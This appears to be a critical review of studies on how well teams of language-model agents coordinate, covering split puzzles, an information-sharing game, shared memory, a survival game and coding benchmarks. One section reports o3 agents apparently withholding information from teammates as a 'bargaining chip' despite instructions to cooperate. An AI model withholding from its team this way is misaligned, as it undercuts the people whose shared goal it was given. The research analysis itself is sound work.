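| Partner of GPT-4.1 nano | Two nanos | Mixed pair, partner first | Mixed pair, nano first | Two partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
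| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

All six results are well above halfway, so one capable agent can make up for much of its partner's weakness, but no mixed pair matched two copies of the stronger model. Speaking first helped o3 in the mazes. Here the order made little difference, and GPT-5 did slightly better when it spoke second. Whether the stronger model should speak first may therefore depend on the task or the models.

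### What a longer prompt recovered

If pairs fail because they skip stages, telling them not to skip any should help. *The Collaboration Tax* added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to cite the source of every claim, ask a specific question in their second message, and write out the combined facts before they proposed an answer. Before either agent could end the conversation, the other had to redo the working.

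The four instructions together recovered 38% of the gap, give or take 14 percentage points. The experimenters then left out one instruction at a time.

| Instructions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% ± 14 |
| Without citing sources | 28% ± 15 |
| Without asking a question | 18% ± 13 |
| Without combining the facts | 36% ± 14 |
| Without redoing the working | 10% ± 13 |

The instruction to redo the working seems to have mattered most, although the intervals overlap. Leaving out the instruction to combine the facts hardly changed the result, even though failure to combine them was the best single predictor of a large gap. Perhaps an agent has to combine the facts anyway when it redoes the working.

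The 38% is less certain than its interval suggests. The main analysis reports an improvement of 7.9 points, but a separate check on conversation length gives 3.7 points. In that check, the pairs averaged 0.40 before the change, well below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models. The test therefore probably relied mostly on weaker models and doesn't show how much the prompt would help GPT-5. The conversations also took fewer turns but contained 43% more text, so the pairs may have improved partly because they wrote more.

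*The Collaboration Tax* argues that the failures must be behavioural, because a few sentences of instruction couldn't fix a limit on reasoning. This is reasonable for the failures that the prompt fixed. The models could ask, combine and check when told to, so neither the division of the puzzle nor a lack of ability made those failures inevitable. But knowing when to do these things without being told is also an ability. In the mazes, o3 wrote out its map and asked about hidden cells without such instructions, while GPT-4.1 mini did not. A prompt may get a weaker model to do some of what a stronger model would do by itself.

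The part that the prompt didn't recover is harder to explain. The agents may not have followed the instructions fully, better instructions might have recovered more, or the weaker models may have made mistakes that no instruction could prevent. The limit on conversation length explains very little, since leaving out the 4% of conversations that reached it lowers the average ratio gap only from 28.1% to 27.4%. The remainder is also poor evidence that splitting information imposes a minimum gap, because GPT-5's gap was only 6 points with no extra instructions.

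### Why these puzzles are an easy case

In both studies, the agents knew that a partner held the missing information. In the mazes, question marks showed them which cells to ask about. Neither study therefore tests the hardest case for a team, in which nothing prompts an agent to ask for the fact it needs.

The tests used only two agents at a time, and no orchestrator divided the work. A third agent would create more ways to lose information, and an orchestrator could split a puzzle badly before the conversation began. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real work. The fall in the gap is therefore strong evidence about one kind of failure, in which agents don't pool facts they know are divided between them, but much weaker evidence about mis-delegation.

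### Guessing a number without messages

In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, the agents couldn't share information. Each agent in a group proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

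Agents that all reason the same way do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. Suppose ten agents' guesses total 140 and the target is 150. If each adds five, the total jumps to 190. If each then subtracts five, they are back at 140. To break this cycle, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs, but nobody can assign these roles.

GPT-4.1 groups could solve the task, though their odds of success fell by about 8% with each extra member. The small Llama 3.1 8B model mostly failed to break out of the cycle. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and the larger Llama 3.1 70B succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1.

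Riedl attributes the small model's failure to a weaker ability to reason about what others will do. But asking GPT-4.1 agents to think about the others didn't significantly raise their success rate, although it led them to take on more distinct roles. Making the agents' answers more random helped, presumably because it stopped identical agents from all making the same move.

The comparison between the two Llama models fits the idea that coordination failures fade with capability, at least among fairly weak models. It doesn't show how large the coordination gap was, because Riedl didn't test an agent working alone. An agent that chose the whole total itself could find the target quickly by halving the range after each guess.

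Agents running Qwen3, which Riedl describes as a reasoning model, had the separate problem of getting stuck in endless reasoning loops. They were trying to reconcile a sensible strategy for one guesser with feedback that depended on the whole group. Qwen3 groups still succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 groups, so the loops seem to have wasted computation more than they reduced accuracy.

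## Sharing, withholding and checking what a partner wrote

Two agents with half a maze each can't finish without talking, so the split puzzles mostly measured whether agents could pool their facts. According to *The Collaboration Tax*, the most capable models lost the least by having to do this. But in a larger team, an agent often has information that only a teammate needs, and it may not share it even when it can. It may also never look at a teammate's notes, even if it is able to use them.

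Researchers can separate what agents can do from what they tend to do by making coordination so easy that ability should hardly matter. They can also supply a step that an agent left out and test whether the agent completes the rest. Studies that do this find large differences between models that have no simple relationship to capability.

### A game in which helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of one model play the staff of a company. Each agent started with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. It always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. To complete a task, it only had to collect those pieces and submit a list of them, which earned $10,000.

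A public directory shows who holds each piece. The game lasts 20 rounds, and every agent gets one turn per round, in random order. During its turn, an agent can make unlimited requests, transfers and submissions for free. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy and earns nothing for sending it, but every agent has instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so it completes two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, or 10 two-round cycles, ten agents complete about 10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 cycles = 200 tasks. A simple script that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more than 200 because copies spread during the game and later tasks needed fewer requests.

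Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of the script's total, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%, although o3 is more capable than o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and tasks completed was 0.16 (p = 0.71). Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be negative, zero or strongly positive. Capability was also measured roughly, using the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the chat answers they prefer.

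Comparisons between related models are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (79% against 30%), and GPT-5 mini did better than the older GPT-4.1 mini (39% against 6%). However, o3 did much worse than a less capable related model, which shows that this can happen but not that it is typical.

### Automating half of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why teams fell short. In one version, the system asked every holder for every missing piece in each round, and the agents only had to reply and submit their tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the script's total.

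| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well only when the system made requests on its behalf, so it seems to have had trouble asking. The three models that did best with automated replies, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, did badly with automated requests. Yadav and colleagues infer that these models could play the game but withheld or delayed information.

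o3-mini's results don't fit that reading well. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received. (Another table in the paper gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs, so the paper may define the response rate in two ways.) Automating the requests gave the agents less to do and ensured that the requests were made perfectly, yet the agents' output fell by two thirds. A general unwillingness to share should have lowered output in the normal game as well.

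The published averages imply that automating requests also raised the total number of messages from roughly 450 to roughly 800 per game. In the automated games, o3-mini answered 77% of requests and submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already had all four pieces, compared with 95% in the normal game. Leaving a finished task unsubmitted isn't withholding, and it costs the agent revenue and blocks one of its two places for new tasks. The agents may have lost track of things among so many requests, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

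A low response rate isn't good evidence of withholding either. In a version with 20 agents, the script that always sends what others ask for had a response rate of only 85%, presumably because several holders received the same request and the game ignores duplicates. With more explicit instructions, DeepSeek-R1 completed 82% of the script's total while answering 57% of requests.

### What o3 was doing

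There is better evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. The agents wrote private notes about their strategy in each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for words associated with withholding and bargaining. They found such language in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5 mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information a "great bargaining chip".

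However, o3 may have misunderstood the rules and thought that sending a piece of information meant losing it. Another of its notes reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." It had no need to wait, because agents keep a copy of what they send. The example prompt in the paper's appendix includes an instruction to "transfer" information and doesn't mention the copy, although an agent could work it out from the pieces that stay on its list. The prompt also shows how much each agent has earned, which might suggest a competition.

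o3 was not good at pursuing its own interests either. In the normal game, it submitted only 45% of the tasks it could have completed, but it submitted all of them when the system handled the replies. So some of its low score came from difficulty in handling replies and submitting tasks at the same time.

Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best policy in three steps (ask, send, submit). The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid from each agent the other agents' earnings, the public system messages and its own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of tasks completed, out of about 204.

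| Model | Normal game | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is strong evidence that o3 could already share much more than it did. The bonus helped o3-mini far less, which again suggests that o3-mini had a different problem. GPT-5 mini gained most from the explicit steps, although its results in the automated versions had indicated that it could play but wouldn't share. The remedies therefore don't separate the models by type of problem as neatly as the paper claims.

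Still, some of the remedies doubled or tripled a model's output, and none made it more capable. So o3 and GPT-5 mini could have avoided much of their shortfall without gaining ability, even with the work divided. Even the best models did worse in a larger team. With 20 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% of the script's total and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%.

### A shared store that looks private

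The agents in Yadav and colleagues' game knew that they had teammates. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that didn't know this. Each of four agents received a short arithmetic task and a place to save notes. The prompt described this place as attached to the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

Two of the four agents each needed a number that the other had to calculate. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by a value called C_A, which it was not told. The other had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and multiply the sum by C_B. If both saved their sums under the names given in the task, each could find the other's sum in the store and answer 1,326. The remaining two agents had ordinary arithmetic problems that they could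 finish alone.

Abrahamsson and colleagues count a run as coordinated if any agent read an entry that another agent had written. This definition is generous enough to include the run above, in which an agent with an ordinary sum opened an entry that happened to have the same name as its own, saw a wrong number and ignored it. The last column of the table is stricter, because both members of the pair had to give the right answer.

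| Model | Coordinated runs | Runs in which one of the pair saved something | Runs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 48 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 49 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 30 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
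| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1 | 0 |

Larger models didn't consistently coordinate better. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's small tier, always coordinated, while the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. GPT-5 nano coordinated far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within OpenAI's models, though, the stricter measure looks more like a capability trend. GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in 96% of runs and GPT-5.4's in 68%, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4 mini and 31% for GPT-5 nano.

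A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results. With the original prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in 50 of 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 4 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 7 of 28, less often than before, and 49 of GPT-5.4's 50 runs were unusable because its replies were badly formatted. When the researcher wrote new prompts, even GPT-6 Astra fell to 41 of 50. The differences between models are therefore fairly robust, but the exact rates depend on wording and software.

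### Writing and looking again

Most of the variation came from whether agents saved anything. In 501 runs, a list of the store's contents showed an agent an entry by someone else, and in 493 of those runs some agent went on to read another's entry. Abrahamsson and colleagues confirmed this by putting the partner's number in the store before the start, using two models that rarely saved anything themselves. Claude Sonnet 5's pairs then succeeded in 48 of 50 runs in the original system and 50 of 50 in the rebuilt one. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had saved nothing in 100 runs of the original system, succeeded every time.

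The agents that saved their results were probably not trying to help anyone. When the researchers gave each agent a store of its own, GPT-6 Astra saved its result just as often, in 50 of 50 runs, and no pair succeeded. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so the agents couldn't have known that their stores were separate. In a search of the written reasoning of 381 agents that had read another's entry, only 21 mentioned another party, and none of these was GPT-6 Astra.

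The experiment measures a habit of keeping notes that happens to help a partner. Claude Sonnet 5 had just worked out a two-digit number that remained visible in its record of previous steps, so it had no obvious reason to save the number. Its low score is therefore not a sign that it is uncooperative, and it might behave very differently in a team whose members know about one another.

Checking the store a second time mattered as much as writing to it. The original prompt included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, GPT-6 Astra's coordination fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 in both versions of the system. Every agent looked at the store on its first step, when it was still empty, and the partner's first entry usually appeared one step later. Nearly all GPT-6 Astra agents given the instruction looked again and found the entry, but none did when the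 instruction was missing, and fewer saved their own results.

This is a small-scale example of a problem that better reasoning alone might not solve. An agent that has found a store empty has no evidence that anything will appear there later. A general habit of checking again would help, as would one sentence of guidance from the team's designer.

### How much the models reasoned

The researchers meant to run every model at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model thinks before it replies. Anthropic's system rejected the setting for Claude Haiku 4.5, so that model ran at its default effort while Claude Sonnet 5 ran at low effort. This mismatch could explain the difference between them in the original experiment, but not in the rebuilt version, where both ran at low effort and the difference remained (50 of 50 against 4 of 50).

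Neither version tested the strongest models at high reasoning effort, so the low-effort results may not show what those models would do with more time to think. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In the rebuilt system, GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 22 of 30 usable runs with no reasoning and in 7 of 28 with low effort, mainly because it saved its results less often when reasoning. Different runs were unusable in the two conditions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

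### Coordination in a survival game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a benchmark in which agents are told they are on a team. Three agents explore a game world, gather resources, make tools, build and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target at the same time. Others are handovers, which one agent starts and another must finish soon afterwards. Agents receive the rules for these jobs and can send messages to the whole team.

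ALEM gives separate scores for ordinary progress in the game and for jobs that require coordination, each as a percentage of the maximum. These are results for ten of the 13 models at the hardest setting, with the team made up of copies of one model:

| Model | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
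| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Coordination scores don't rise steadily with parameter count (the number in each model's name, in billions). Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Qwen3.5 35B, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than Qwen3.5 9B. But parameter count is a poor measure of capability, partly because some of these models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time (about three billion for Qwen3.5 35B).

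Ordinary progress is a better guide to how capable a model is in this world, and coordination follows it fairly closely. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.67 across all 13 models and about 0.86 without GPT-5.4. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an agent that can't find its way around will fail at joint jobs too. Still, ALEM is weak evidence that coordination is independent of capability, and it shows more clearly that there can be large exceptions to the correlation.

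GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score for ordinary progress at every difficulty, but its coordination score never exceeded 7%. Its agents traded more than any other model's but revived fallen teammates only about half as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. Tessera and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 only ten times at each difficulty, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation because its coordination score was low at all three.

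Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% when its agents couldn't send messages, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. The agents often used messages to agree on timing, which simultaneous jobs require. Mixing models also made coordination worse. All six mixed teams scored below the average of their three models' scores when each model worked with copies of itself. The average gap was 3.3 points.

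ALEM and the shared-store experiment rank Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in opposite orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated best in ALEM but never through the shared store, while GPT-5.4 did badly in ALEM but always coordinated through the store. Reasoning effort may explain some of the difference. Both models reasoned at a high setting in ALEM, where cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to the minimum reduced its coordination score from 17.5% to 9.7%. It is also likely that models have no single tendency to coordinate. Agreeing on a joint action and leaving notes where someone else might find them are different behaviors, and a model can do one without the other.

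### Whether solo training explains it

These uneven habits may arise because developers train models mostly to work alone. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard methods all treat the world as something that doesn't respond to the model. A model learns from a fixed collection of text, then from a reward model that stays the same during training, and developers measure its progress on fixed benchmarks. This is a position paper and reports no experiments with agent teams.

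Their main argument concerns what happens when such a system meets others that adapt to it. They imagine booking agents that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in restaurants that are fully booked. If θ stands for the settings that training adjusts, J for how well the system does once deployed, and πⱼ for the behaviour of another party j, the effect of further training is

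dJ/dθ = (direct effect) + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ).

The direct effect is the gain if nobody else changes. The sum adds up each party's reaction, multiplied by how much that reaction affects the system. If the reactions are harmful and strong enough, training that improves the system on past data makes it do worse in the world.

This argument applies poorly to teams that share one goal. The derivation assumes that other parties' reactions hurt the system, as the restaurants' overbooking does. Teammates who adapt to each other would normally help, making the sum positive. Trivedi and colleagues also use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements rather than bad ones, which is much broader than sending a colleague a sales figure.

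They consider the objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict how everyone will respond. They reply that predictions change the behaviour they predict, as in financial markets, where traders remove a pattern by exploiting it. This is a reasonable point about competitors, but an agent in Yadav and colleagues' game doesn't need to predict anything to know that it should send what a teammate asks for, because sending is the best policy whatever the others do. The reply gives no reason to think that failures to send would persist in more capable models.

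A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible for agent teams. Training a model alone never rewards it for writing notes that only someone else would use, or penalizes it for failing to look at a partner's work. More training of the same kind might make the model much better at tasks without improving these habits. This would fit GPT-6 Astra's failure to look at the store again without being told to, and perhaps GPT-5.4's scores in ALEM. Solo training less obviously explains why o3 would bargain.

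Models also differ widely in how well they share. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of the possible tasks in the free-sharing game with no special instructions. If solo training alone explained poor sharing, and all these models had it, we would expect Gemini to share badly too. Perhaps its training included more teamwork, but companies publish too little about their training to check, which makes the solo-training explanation hard to refute with existing models.

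ALEM offers a limited comparison with agents that trained as a team. After a billion steps of practice in the game, the best of them scored 17.6% for coordination at the hardest setting, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro with no practice. That counts against the claim that a model needs team training to coordinate well. But the trained agents started with no knowledge of language or the world, so the result may be better evidence about the value of general knowledge than about team training.

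A fairer test would train two copies of one language model with the same compute, one on solo tasks and the other on team tasks, then give both an unfamiliar team task. It would count against the explanation if both copies shared information and checked their partners' work equally often, or if these habits improved steadily over the solo copy's training. Experiments that train agents for teamwork could make this comparison if they also measured the effect of the same amount of solo training.

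## Delegating and merging work in coding teams

Coordination failures are easier to inspect in software, because the team produces a program that either passes its tests or fails. When an agent ignores a warning or receives a poorly scoped assignment, the resulting errors often appear in the code.

### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asks for two new features in the same program. In the paired version, each of two agents sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot open each other's copies. Software then merges their changes, and the pair passes only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent adds both features.

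The designers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features can coexist, but chose features that overlap. In 77% of tasks, the reference solutions produce a merge conflict, where both change the same code and the merging software can't automatically choose which version to keep.

The published counts give these scores:

| Model | Solo | Pair | Coordination gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
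| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 points | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 points | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 points | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 points | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 points | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the two leading models' paired scores as 25%, about half of what one agent achieves. The table provides no evidence that the gap between paired and solo scores shrinks with capability. The weakest model has the smallest gap in both absolute and relative terms, but it solved only 41 tasks alone, so its ratio is unreliable.

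Teamwork lowered GPT-5's score by 6 points on the puzzles in *The Collaboration Tax* and by 20 points in CooperBench. One likely reason is that the puzzle pairs worked towards a single answer that both could check. In CooperBench, each agent has its own job and neither sees the combined program.

### What the messages achieved

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. With a plain merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents passed 20.4% of tasks when they could send messages and 13.9% when they couldn't. The evaluation then tries to repair failed merges, first by keeping both sides of a conflict and then with a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After those repairs, the pairs passed 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. The messages seem to have mainly prevented conflicts that software could resolve.

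Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to write. In one task, two agents had to extend the same function in Jinja, a tool for generating text from templates. The first was adding an option for case-sensitive grouping, which should have been off by default, and the second was adding an option for reverse order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent reported that case sensitivity was now on by default, and the first didn't object.

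The prompt may have encouraged agents to talk about line numbers. It included an instruction that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and repeated requests for exact line ranges, but nothing about agreeing on how the features should behave.

### A warning that changed nothing

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if that work didn't exist.
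- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised, or promised something its partner had no way to check.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange what they needed, for instance because a direct question got no answer.

The first cause is similar to ignored input, which accounts for only 1.9% of the labels in MAST. The two figures count different things, and with 50 runs the first cause's true share could plausibly be from 30% to 55%. Still, ignored input looks much more common when each agent has its own job and its own copy of the code.

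In one run, agent A was adding a pattern that recognises GUIDs, a type of identifier, and agent B was adding a pattern for another type. A warned B not to add A's part, because "that WILL create a merge conflict". B answered that it would add the complete section, including A's GUID pattern. The merged program kept B's copy of the pattern, which lacked the curly braces in A's version, and the GUID tests failed.

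*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes B as acknowledging the warning and proceeding anyway. The published part of B's reply contains no explicit acknowledgement, but B did what A had warned against. B may have copied A's work to prevent a conflict, since two branches that make the same addition merge without one. If so, the attempt failed because B copied the work carelessly.

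The researchers think that training, rather than better prompts, will solve the problem. Later results from their benchmark suggest that changing how agents share code can also help a great deal.

### The same tasks with GPT-5.5

In May 2026 the CooperBench project published a run of the benchmark with GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. The run seems to come from the benchmark's own developers. The report lists no authors, but its data is in the CooperBench account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and an active member of that account, "arpandeepk", is presumably Arpandeep Khatua.

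One GPT-5.5 agent passed 56% of the tasks and two peers passed 51%, so the coordination gap was 5 points, down from 20 one generation earlier. The newer model may not account for the whole drop, because the peers could now also share code through git, a system that records changes and lets programmers fetch one another's versions. The agents also ran in a different program, Codex instead of OpenHands.

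On a fixed subset of 50 tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports GPT-5.5 peers without shared git as well, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Model and agent program | Shared git? | Tasks | Solo | Peers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | No | 652 | 48% | 28% | 20 points |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | No | 50 | 51% | 27% | 24 points |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Yes | 50 | 51% | 56% | −5 points |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Yes | 652 | 56% | 51% | 5 points |
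| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | Yes | 50 | 56% | 42% | 14 points |

GPT-5.5 agents working as peers did no better than GPT-5 agents without shared git, but GPT-5.5's score doubled once they had it. Most of the apparent progress between generations therefore seems to come from the setup.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests because each score comes from only about 50 tasks. The 24-point gap could be anything from about 5 points to over 40, which could easily hide a modest improvement in the model's own coordination. The developers also treat differences of about 7 points on the subset as noise. The agent program matters too, since peers running in mini-swe-agent, a simpler program, still lost 14 points with shared git (last row).

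Sharing code also created a new failure. In 32% of the full run's pairs, the two peers submitted identical changes. According to the report, this happened because agents fetched each other's work and ended up with only one feature's solution.

### What a lead agent adds

The May run also tested two-agent teams with a lead and a member, who shared a task list and a folder called a scratchpad. The lead added one feature itself, collected the member's changes, merged them with its own and reran the tests. These teams passed 61% of the tasks when they had a set of formal commands for requests and replies, and 62% without it.

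That is 5 or 6 points better than one agent, but the single agent in the report didn't have the same compute as the team, so the difference doesn't measure the advantage of using a team. The 61% also excludes 16 tasks, and counting them as failures would lower it to 60%.

The lead helps because its version should already contain both features, so it can still pass when its changes conflict with the member's. When two peers' changes conflict, the evaluation falls back on the first agent's version, which lacks the second feature. The teams had more conflicts than the peers (79% of pairs against 56%) but still passed more tasks.

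The same arrangement makes the lead a single point of failure. If the lead breaks the program while combining the features, both features fail, and no one else has a complete version. In 87% of the teams' failures, no tests ran, usually because the changes didn't apply or the program couldn't load. The figure for peers was 72%.

Those percentages are shares of failures, however, and the teams with a lead failed less often. About 34% of all their tasks ended in a broken program, compared with 35% for peers. The lead reduced the share of tasks in which the program ran but failed its tests, from about 14% to 5%. So having a lead appears to make little difference to how often programs break.

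The tools around the agents mattered as much as the roles. On the 50-task subset, the full team passed 62% of tasks, compared with 42% without the task list and 33% without the scratchpad. Removing the formal commands raised the score to 70%, though that increase may be noise.

Across these setups, the same GPT-5.5 model in the same agent program passed between 27% and 70% of the subset. The solo score on the whole benchmark rose by only 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

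With mini-swe-agent, the lead's advantage almost disappeared (58% for the team, 56% alone), and a repeat of the team run scored 50%. The developers found that 22 of one team's failures came from merges without conflicts. In some, both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. The developers attribute these failures to how the agents divided the work, which would make them mis-delegation.

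### Taking turns

*CooperAgents* (June 2026), a CooperBench follow-up that used GPT-5.5 and mini-swe-agent, compared agents working in parallel with agents working in turn. When they worked in turn, the second agent started from the first one's finished code.

The developers looked for losses caused by teamwork, meaning features that a single agent got right but a team broke. They found none in 28 pairs when the agents took turns, but found them in 7 of 28 when a planner split the work and the agents ran in parallel.

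The developers also had a planner try to split 14 closely connected tasks into subtasks that wouldn't conflict. Merging still produced a conflict in 12 of the 14 tasks. The developers argue that a clean split requires knowing which parts of the program each subtask will change, and that nobody knows this until someone has written the code.

This resembles the engineer's argument that no one can divide product design well without understanding most of it. It doesn't show that some coordination failures will persist however capable the models become, because a more capable planner could predict more of the changes or sketch the code before dividing it. But a planner gains little from delegating if it must first write most of the program.

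Taking turns didn't remove every problem. Agents working in sequence passed 5 of those 14 tasks, the same number as a single agent. In the typical failure, the second agent broke the first one's feature. When each agent had to leave behind a test that later agents must keep passing, the score rose to 8. On a second set of 14 tasks without such breakages, the score fell from 9 to 8 with this requirement. The samples are small, and the developers designed the test requirement after studying failures in the first set.

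### When every task contains a conflict

Agents don't always belong to a team with one goal. Two developers may each send an agent to change the same program without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this case, ParallACT. In complementary tasks, the two changes must agree on an interface, such as the name and format of a value that one part passes to the other. In contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions rewrite the same code in incompatible ways, although a joint solution exists.

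They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents in turn | 54% | 77% |
| In parallel, each told the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The orchestrator saw both requests but had to delegate all the coding. It scored 4 and 9 points lower than a single agent, differences small enough that they could be due to chance in a test of this size. This is some of the best evidence that a strong model can delegate coding work without losing much, although the benchmark had already divided the work into two requests. Six setups with three open models lost more, 14 and 13 points on average. But on the tasks that all the models attempted, the open models working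 alone did about as well as Opus 4.8, so general capability doesn't obviously explain the difference.

Agents that don't know about each other can't coordinate, however capable they are, so we can't learn much about the model from the last row. The row above it is more informative, because an agent could have pasted its whole request into a message, yet messaging barely raised the scores. The best of four messaging arrangements reached 32% and 77%. When the researchers gave each agent its partner's request directly and told both to solve the two requests together, most of the gap disappeared. Part of that gain may come from the instruction, since each agent could then try to write the full solution alone.

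Mediratta and colleagues found that agents usually discussed the right topics but often read messages too late or not at all. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design and still failed, sometimes because each agent left the merging to the other and sometimes because small differences in naming or style caused a conflict. In 58% of the contradictory failures among parallel agents, both halves passed their own tests, but no combination of the two worked.

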